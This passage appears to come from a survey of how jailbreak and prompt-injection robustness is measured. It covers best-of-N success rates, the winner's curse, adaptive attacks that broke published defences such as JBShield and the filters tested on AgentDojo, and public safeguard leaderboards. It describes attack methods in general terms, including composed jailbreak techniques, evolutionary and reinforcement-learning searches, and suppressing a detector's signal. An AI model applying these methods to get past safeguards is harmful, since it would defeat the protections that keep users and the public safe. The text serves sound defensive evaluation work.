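The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, often fails for real successes over many attempts. We can compare it with results from the security firm Gray Swan's test of a 2025 Anthropic model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured ASR (%) | ASR predicted from the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
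| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |

The prediction is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100, probably because some cases are much harder for the attacker than others. The attacker succeeds early on the easy cases, so later attempts go to cases where p is small.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. In a test reported by VentureBeat, the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, and prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would predict almost 100% by then.

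Calculating a separate p for each request doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, then used the formula with each request's own success rate to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 12 points on average, and the misses were too low. A request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts it will never succeed, though its true p might be 0.5%.

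Their alternative assumes that the values of p across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When N is large, this gives

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have a very low p, so the share still unbroken falls slowly as attempts increase. Using the measured ASR after 100 attempts and the fitted α, this method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. It still assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, and it predicts what the judge will report, including any false successes.

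Which attack is worst can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters and capitals had a lower ASR on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write attacks, but a higher ASR by the 15th. "Worst attack" therefore has no definite meaning unless the tester states the number of attempts.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model testing, recommends fixing the attempt budgets before the test and reporting results at each one, with confidence intervals. Otherwise testers could choose the most favourable point on the curve afterwards. The survey also recommends describing how each attack makes its attempts. The simple formula doesn't fit near-identical prompts, which add little to earlier attempts, or attacks that learn from the model's replies, which may improve as they go.

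### The highest of many noisy rates

Chance alone can make the worst attack look stronger than it is. Suppose 30 attacks each truly succeed on 10% of requests, and a tester tries each one on 50 requests. Each attack should succeed about five times, but some will succeed more often by chance, and the tester reports the highest result as the worst case.

To calculate the expected result, assume that all the outcomes are independent, both between requests and between attacks. Let F(k) be the probability that one attack has at most k successes. All 30 attacks have at most k successes with probability F(k)^30, so

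expected highest ASR = (1/50) × sum over k from 0 to 49 of [ 1 − F(k)^30 ]

F comes from the binomial distribution with 50 trials and a 10% chance of success. The sum is about 9.7 successes, so the expected highest ASR is 19.4%. A single attack has about a 2.5% chance of reaching ten successes (an ASR of 20%), but the chance that at least one of the 30 does is about 52%.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the tester chose the attack before seeing the results. For ten successes in 50, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

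Increasing the number of requests fourfold, to 200 per attack, lowers the expected highest ASR to about 14.5% and roughly halves the excess. Image benchmarks have much less of this problem because they often use thousands of pictures. At 3% accuracy on 10,000 pictures, chance typically moves the result by less than 0.2 points.

The example probably exaggerates the bias in a real jailbreak benchmark. Benchmarks usually test all the attacks on the same requests, so an unusually easy set raises every success rate together and gives the luckiest attack less of an advantage over the rest. The bias is also small when one attack is clearly ahead. On the Jailbreak Foundry grid, the top attack on GPT-OSS-120B was about 31 points ahead of the next, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead.

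Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 ability benchmarks for language models, where the winner is the top-scoring model instead of the strongest attack. The top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest excess was on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models.

They estimate the excess by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement, and ranking the models again on each set. Each time, they record how far the top model's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average these differences and scale the result to the benchmark's full size. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for correlation between them. Testers could use the same method for jailbreaks by drawing requests and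 keeping all the attacks' results on each request together.

A simpler remedy is to retest the worst attack on new requests. In the example above, the retest would give 10% on average, because the luck that put the attack first would not affect the new results. An ordinary confidence interval is also valid for the retest, since the tester chose the attack beforehand. If the attack succeeded on 20 of 200 new requests, the interval would be about 7% to 15%.

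Retesting only the top attack can underestimate the worst case, because a stronger attack may have come second by chance. When several attacks have similar success rates, a tester should retest all of them. If the report will again give only the highest rate, the tester should then measure that attack on another set of requests.

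## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

The worst result over a fixed suite is only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, because an attacker may use an attack outside the suite. If a classifier keeps 60% accuracy under the worst attack in the suite, its accuracy under the worst attack that the threat model permits could be anything from 0% to 60%. For a language model, the best permitted attack would have an ASR at least as high as the highest in the suite, leaving aside luck and errors by the judge. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing alone cannot show this for any image or language-model defence, although the certified defences described earlier come with a proof.

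Most suites consist of static attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence does. AutoAttack runs a fresh search on every network, but it always searches the same way. In an adaptive attack, someone studies a particular defence and designs or tunes the attack to get past it.

### Image defences that passed the usual tests

When an image defence passes a standard test but fails a tailored one, it is usually because of gradient masking, which hides harmful changes from a gradient search without removing them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, some add randomness that changes the gradient each time, and some run a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

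"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within each paper's threat model, its attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, leaving five of the seven with 5% accuracy or less. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of these, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, kept 47% accuracy, slightly more than its current RobustBench score.

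Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that a gradient search misses.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network shows the second sign, because it did far worse against the Boundary Attack than against PGD. Researchers began to treat a defence with none of the five signs as free of masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case.

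By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with some adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the designers had reported, although almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks of their own.

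Those earlier tests fell short partly because their designers often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Some tests also maximised a quantity that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known tools, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If so, adding more attacks to a benchmark cannot solve the problem by itself.

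Programming mistakes can also make a defence look strong. Carlini's *yet another broken defense* (2024) describes an image defence from a leading security conference. The defence's accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini changed one line of its evaluation code. The designers then proposed an extra component, but changing one more line broke that too.

Attackers make mistakes as well. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that an attack on another image defence exceeded the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 by up to a factor of 20. When the attack was kept within the limit, the defence retained some of its robustness. The upper-bound argument therefore works only if every attack in the test stays within the threat model.

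### Twelve language-model defences

When researchers began defending language models, they mostly went back to static tests or to generic attacks with small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. Prompting defences add protective wording to the model's input, training defences teach the model to resist example attacks, and filters are separate classifiers meant to detect attacks. Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

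Nasr and colleagues used four families of attacker. One follows gradients, one trains a language model by reinforcement learning, and one uses a language model to improve on earlier attempts in an evolutionary search. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

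They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office and travel tasks using software tools whose output contains a prompt injection. The figures below for adaptive attacks come from the evolutionary search. The filters and MELON were tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model being protected.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, static attacks (%) | ASR, adaptive search (%) |
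|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2 | 96 |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0 | 89 |

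The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker had an ASR of 98% against RPO, a prompting defence, and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, both training defences. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that its defence, which uses a secret check, missed almost no attacks, but the attacker got past it every time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge probably doesn't explain these rates.

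Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ. The underlying model matters too. Spotlighting's 1% comes from combining it with the MetaSecAlign model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it let through 28% of the static attacks, barely fewer than the 30% with no defence. The jump from 1% to above 95% therefore exaggerates how well Spotlighting did against static attacks without help from the model's own training.

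GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the pattern of defences failing against adaptive attacks. Static attacks never succeeded against it, with or without an added defence. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, which seems too strong given the 28-point drop with Spotlighting. But they ran the search only once per scenario and note that its results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a search with a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini.

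PIGuard scored better, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search had an ASR of 76% with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design. In the tests against filters, the search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outside attacker might not see.

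As a group, the human participants beat every challenge they were set. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attacked. This comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Among the individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Attackers can succeed on every challenge even when most of their attempts fail. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. Participants didn't put equal effort into the two cases, but MELON probably made the attack much harder, though it didn't prevent it.

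Adaptive attacks also did more damage in other studies, though the gap was not always so wide. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues got past eight prompt-injection defences, with an attack success rate above 50% against each, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). In *PISmith* (2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues trained an attacker that could only query the defended model, and found that leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

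*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest attack success rate for each of several defences and averaged them. This average rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 points on a Llama model. The study used existing automated attacks, so a person who tailored an attack to each defence might have widened the gap.

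### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong standard, because real attackers have finite budgets and weigh the cost of an attack against the gain. A defender should therefore aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than stop every one.

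They give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, even though the second takes ten times as many attempts to break.

Some attempts also have worse consequences for the attacker than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is a flawed measure of an attack's burden on the attacker. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, illustrate this with the social network X, where an account can post 2,400 times a day but loses access after five to ten violations. About half the queries in a typical attack on an image filter are flagged, so the attacker would lose the account after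 roughly 20 queries. Luo and Han also justify their fixed query budgets by citing the price of queries and the risk that repeated suspicious queries attract attention.

Nasr and colleagues had already addressed how much computing power an attack needs in their 2025 paper. They wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they follow a long tradition in security of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has enough computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, but they don't consider it secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

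The paper's measurements suggest that the large query budget mattered less than the argument about it implies. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 14 to 46 with a defence, depending on which one, and few attackers would find that expensive.

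A ban after 20 queries would interrupt many of these searches. But anyone can download several of the defences and practise on a private copy, where nobody monitors the queries. Attackers can also try to avoid bans. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by training on its answers, cites OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection.

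The cost of a successful attack is a reasonable way to judge something like a spam filter, where each success is worth little to the attacker. A high cost is less reassuring when one success can do serious harm, or when the attacker can reuse one successful prompt injection on thousands of people.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield detects jailbreaks from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt. It measures one signal for harmful content and another for jailbreaking, and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on Llama 3 8B in its own adaptive attacks.

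In May 2026, Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield again in *Revisiting JBShield*, this time with full knowledge of the model and the defence. Their best attack pushed the harmful-content signal below its threshold. The jailbreak signal stayed high, but JBShield needs both signals to raise an alarm, so it raised none. The ASR was 53.4% against the detector alone, and 30.7% when JBShield's second component also adjusted the activations to steer the model towards a safe answer. Recalibrating the detector with different amounts of data gave ASRs between 43.6% and 64.1%, so the weakness was not due to one particular setting.

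These percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. The 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, from 100 requests. A simpler attack aimed only at the detector also succeeded 47 times, out of 94 candidates, for an ASR of 50%. An attack aimed only at the model's tendency to refuse had an ASR of at most 6.1%. A tester who ran only that last attack would have concluded that JBShield was nearly as strong as its designers reported.

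Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the model's usual pattern for refusals, at three layers and at each of the last five word pieces of the prompt. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f(x). RTV then calculates how unusual the list is compared with a group of ordinary prompts:

d(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

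Here μ is the group's average list, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. RTV computes this distance from the prompt to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is too large. A plainly harmful request can therefore pass RTV, which relies on the model to refuse it.

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. That was a static test, so the researchers designed two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took on average 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The researchers suggest that the attacker faces a conflict, because suppressing the model's refusal makes the 15 numbers less like those of a harmless prompt.

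This result is much better than JBShield's, but the evidence is limited. With only 100 requests, a 95% interval for the ASR runs from about 3% to 14%. Most searches ran close to their limit of 600 steps, and a longer search might have succeeded more often. All the tests used Llama 3 8B.

The 7% figure is not the worst case for RTV either. When the researchers tried nine standard jailbreaks, RTV detected only 58% of the prompts from an older attack in which a second model refines the request, while JBShield detected 77%. The model may have refused some of the prompts that RTV missed, but an attacker would have good reason to try the older attack first. A defence designed to withstand one adaptive attack can still be weak against a static one.

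### Defences that have held so far

Several other defences from 2026 have survived adaptive tests by their own designers. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) presents one for models that read images as well as text. An attack not adapted to the defence succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended model and 12% on the defended one. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded at most 14% of the time. The test used 100 examples and one small model.

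*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that kept its advantage against three automated attackers, though the stronger searches still found weaknesses. JBShield had also passed its designers' adaptive test, so results like these are provisional until independent researchers have tried to break the defence.

Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have a better record. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that kept changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it and let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A program can look for a known secret fairly easily, but no check that simple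 exists for dangerous advice.

Another approach is to have the assistant settle its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that hidden instructions cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left such systems, including one called CaMeL, out of their search tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. For example, an assistant cannot plan everything in advance if its next step depends on the contents of an email.

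The newest models are also harder to attack, even without added defences. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues write that static prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from a public competition run by Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers take this as a sign that human testing is close to its limit. But people wrote those attacks against other models, so the low rate doesn't show how well the new models would resist people who could adapt their attacks to them.

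Kurakin and colleagues then tested models with teams of AI agents that searched for prompt injections together and shared notes. The agents could reliably divert even the most robust models, and every model resisted less well as the attacking agents became more capable. Gemini's external protections were turned off for the test, and the agents were trying to trigger an unrelated but mostly harmless action, such as adding an entry to a health log. A model might follow an injection of that kind and still refuse one that would clearly hurt its user.

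The same report notes that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers because of the risk of misuse, so others cannot rerun them when a new model comes out. Siren, the only open attacker that could be reproduced, had a very low success rate even on the previous generation of models. A published adaptive attack gradually becomes static, so a new defence that withstands it has passed a much weaker test than the original defence faced.

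## Do the safeguards of deployed systems hold against a wide range of attacks?

A company that hosts a language model can train it to refuse harmful requests, add input and output guards, and monitor its reasoning. An outside attacker has to get past all these safeguards, so a realistic test goes through the company's interface.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the flagship models of four companies against a wide range of attacks in mid-2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for each of two models and none for the other two.

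### Attacks assembled from 67 parts

Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The techniques have four roles:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document.
- 21 augmentations add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
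- 17 transforms change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Each attack combines one core strategy with any set of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up. This allows more than 100 million different attacks, of which the researchers tried 1,500. A program chose the parts at random for 1,000 of these, and one experienced tester chose them for the other 500. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly.

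The 360 harmful requests are divided equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and half make the harmful purpose clear. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and disagreed somewhat about the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with industrial and educational uses.

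Trying every attack on every request would take 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages. They did this separately for each model and domain:

1. They try each attack on 8 requests and keep it if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. They try the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and keep those that succeed on at least 12.
3. They try the rest on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeds on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counts as a universal jailbreak.

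The early stages probably discard few universal jailbreaks. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each request has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

Counting universal jailbreaks is closer to measuring worst-attack robustness than to measuring union robustness, because a universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most of a domain. A model could have no universal jailbreaks even if, for every harmful request, at least one attack gets the model to answer.

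### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks or none

This table counts an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. The cost is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Company | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
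| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

Jailbreaks made the two weaker models much more likely to give harmful answers. When the researchers sent each request ten times in its original wording, without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer in 15 of 360 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one.

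The tester's experience also made a large difference. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-chosen ones. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The tester had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, and doing so might raise the success rate further. The two sets of attacks mostly succeeded in the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models' five domains. Random search was therefore a good guide to where the safeguards were weak, but greatly understated how easily a skilled person could get past them.

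Protection also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Grok's and Gemini's interfaces blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer, but none of the plain explosives requests. The companies behind these two models seem to have put their strongest filters on the domains where they fear the worst misuse.

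Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but hardly any of the chemical ones, so the system's resistance to chemical requests probably depends more on the model's own refusals or on later checks. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary chemistry or security questions these safeguards block.

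FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. The $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology. Jailbreaks found at random tended to work in only one domain.

### The Minimal Standard

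Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, developers should ensure that no known or easily found attack built from these techniques reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet it with methods that other companies already use, such as separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activations.

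Finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't show that a model meets the standard, because 1,500 attacks are a tiny fraction of those possible. Timm and colleagues also say that meeting the standard would not make a model secure, because the standard leaves out many attacks and kinds of harm.

### What zero in 1,000 can rule out

Suppose a share p of all the possible attacks are universal jailbreaks for some model. If each random attack is an independent draw, the probability of finding none in 1,000 is

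(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In a space of 100 million attacks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The result still distinguishes these models from Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which 18 of 1,000 attacks were universal jailbreaks. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1.1% to 2.8%, entirely above 0.3%.

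Converting the 0.3% limit to 300,000 attacks assumes that each core strategy makes up an equal part of the attack space. The researchers sampled each strategy equally, so the limit applies to an average that gives every strategy equal weight. But some strategies may allow many more valid combinations than others.

Each core strategy had only about 43 random attacks. With no successes in 43 attacks, a strategy's true success rate could still be as high as 6.7%, so the rate for one strategy could be well above the overall limit.

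The 500 expert-chosen attacks can't be used to tighten this limit, because they are not a random sample. They are better evidence about what an experienced attacker would try first. More than three quarters of them were universal against Grok, so finding none that were universal against Claude or GPT is a strong result for those safeguards.

These results do not cover attacks outside the space. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive searches like those that broke all 12 defences Nasr and colleagues examined, because running one for every attack and request would cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

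### Jailbreaks that the judge missed

GPT-5.4 mini judged each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how many harmful details from a checklist it contained. An attack counted as successful on a request only if the answer passed all three checks. On 600 human-labelled answers, the judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

These errors make the models look safer. Under the formula for measured ASR given earlier, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. But the judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are more complete. Otherwise, it is unlikely that 385 of the 500 expert-chosen attacks would have passed on Grok.

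The problem could be worst in biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would have a measured success rate of about 67% and would not count as universal. Ten expert-chosen attacks did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so a pass is possible with this judge. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini may look stronger in biology than they are because the judge missed some successes.

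The 23.6% may be too low for the full test. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the researchers had people label roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had marked as successes and failures. Of the 206 marked as failures, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. If the judge marked most answers in the full test as failures, as seems likely for random attacks, it would have missed more than 23.6% of the real jailbreaks there.

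The researchers also rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the judge, which could raise the judge's apparent accuracy but not lower it. Before the recheck, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

People read 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and confirmed no jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown. The result suggests that real successes were rare on those models, and that the zeros for their successors are not mainly due to the judge missing jailbreaks.

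### Cost as a measure of robustness

Cost to jailbreak measures how hard a model is to break in terms of money. FAR.AI's simplest version is the spending per universal jailbreak found, shown in the table above, but this is undefined for a model in which no universal jailbreak was found.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend on average to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it works. The attacker tries each candidate attack on 8 requests and, if it succeeds on at least half, tests it on 103 in total. That number is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

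c · [ 8 + s · (103 − 8) ] · (N / W) · R

Here c is the average price of one query, s is the share of attacks that pass the 8-request screen, and N is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly N / W attacks. R raises the cost when the successful attacks are close variants of one idea, because the attacker then has fewer independent chances of success.

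Excluding biology, this formula puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The two methods can give different results for which domain is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak, at $24, but the formula puts it at $206, the highest of the four.

When random search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives no finite cost. The researchers then replace W with 3, roughly the largest expected number of successes consistent with finding none. They therefore estimate that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find.

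That is a lower limit on the average effort required, so a lucky attacker could succeed with less. If 0.3% of attacks were universal, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 10% chance of success within the first 35.

The limit also seems too high for an attacker who screens candidate attacks. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for someone who skips the screen and tests every candidate on 103 requests. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, most need 8 queries instead of 103, and the formula should give a cost up to 13 times lower, or about $1,100. This is still more than any of the formula's results for Grok or Gemini, but the gap is much smaller.

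FAR.AI's headline claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold compares a $58 estimate from the simple method with a $14,200 estimate from the formula. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap, because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried. They warn that the costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

### Two public scoreboards from December 2026

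Testers still measure safeguards in different ways, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed method for comparing them across models. Two more public comparisons appeared on 1 December 2026: Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (launch date from Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*) and a safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026).

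| | Timm and colleagues | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Research nonprofit | Security company | Company that compares AI models |
| Attacks | Fixed combinations of 67 techniques | Jailbreaks of one or several turns | Plain harmful requests and common jailbreak techniques |
| Score | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered |
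| Average or worst case | Closer to worst case, for fixed attacks | Average | Average |

Gray Swan has measured safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. These are the results, in per cent, for three released in mid-November.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the three on both tests. But an average attack success rate of 1.4% could mean that one attack in 70 works every time, and an attacker could reuse that one.

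Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people can adapt their attacks to the model. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November, participants broke all 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

Participants succeeded in 2.8% of all attempts, but this average understates what a capable attacker can do. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. In a similar 2025 contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The models and tasks were different, so the drop from 3.4% to 2.8% does not measure progress.

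Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. It also has a commercial interest, since *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises its pre-release testing to the same kind of developers that the tracker scores. FAR.AI has no such product to sell through its leaderboard, though neither its announcement nor its technical report names a funder for the work.

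Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into one score. Four are existing public tests, and the fifth is its own test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, but a model still cannot get a top score by refusing everything. FAR.AI's count and Gray Swan's break rate do not penalize a model for refusing harmless requests.

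In a combined score, good behaviour on ordinary requests can hide failures under attack, so the separate result of the fifth evaluation is more useful to a reader interested in jailbreaks. That evaluation covers only common techniques, but Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones.

The index tests companies' private models through their own interfaces, while it tests downloadable models without any separate safety filters. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but it means the gap between the two groups reflects the filters as well as the models. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft on its classification of risks, with support from other firms including Gray Swan. Some of these partners make models themselves, so they have an interest in what such an index counts as safe.

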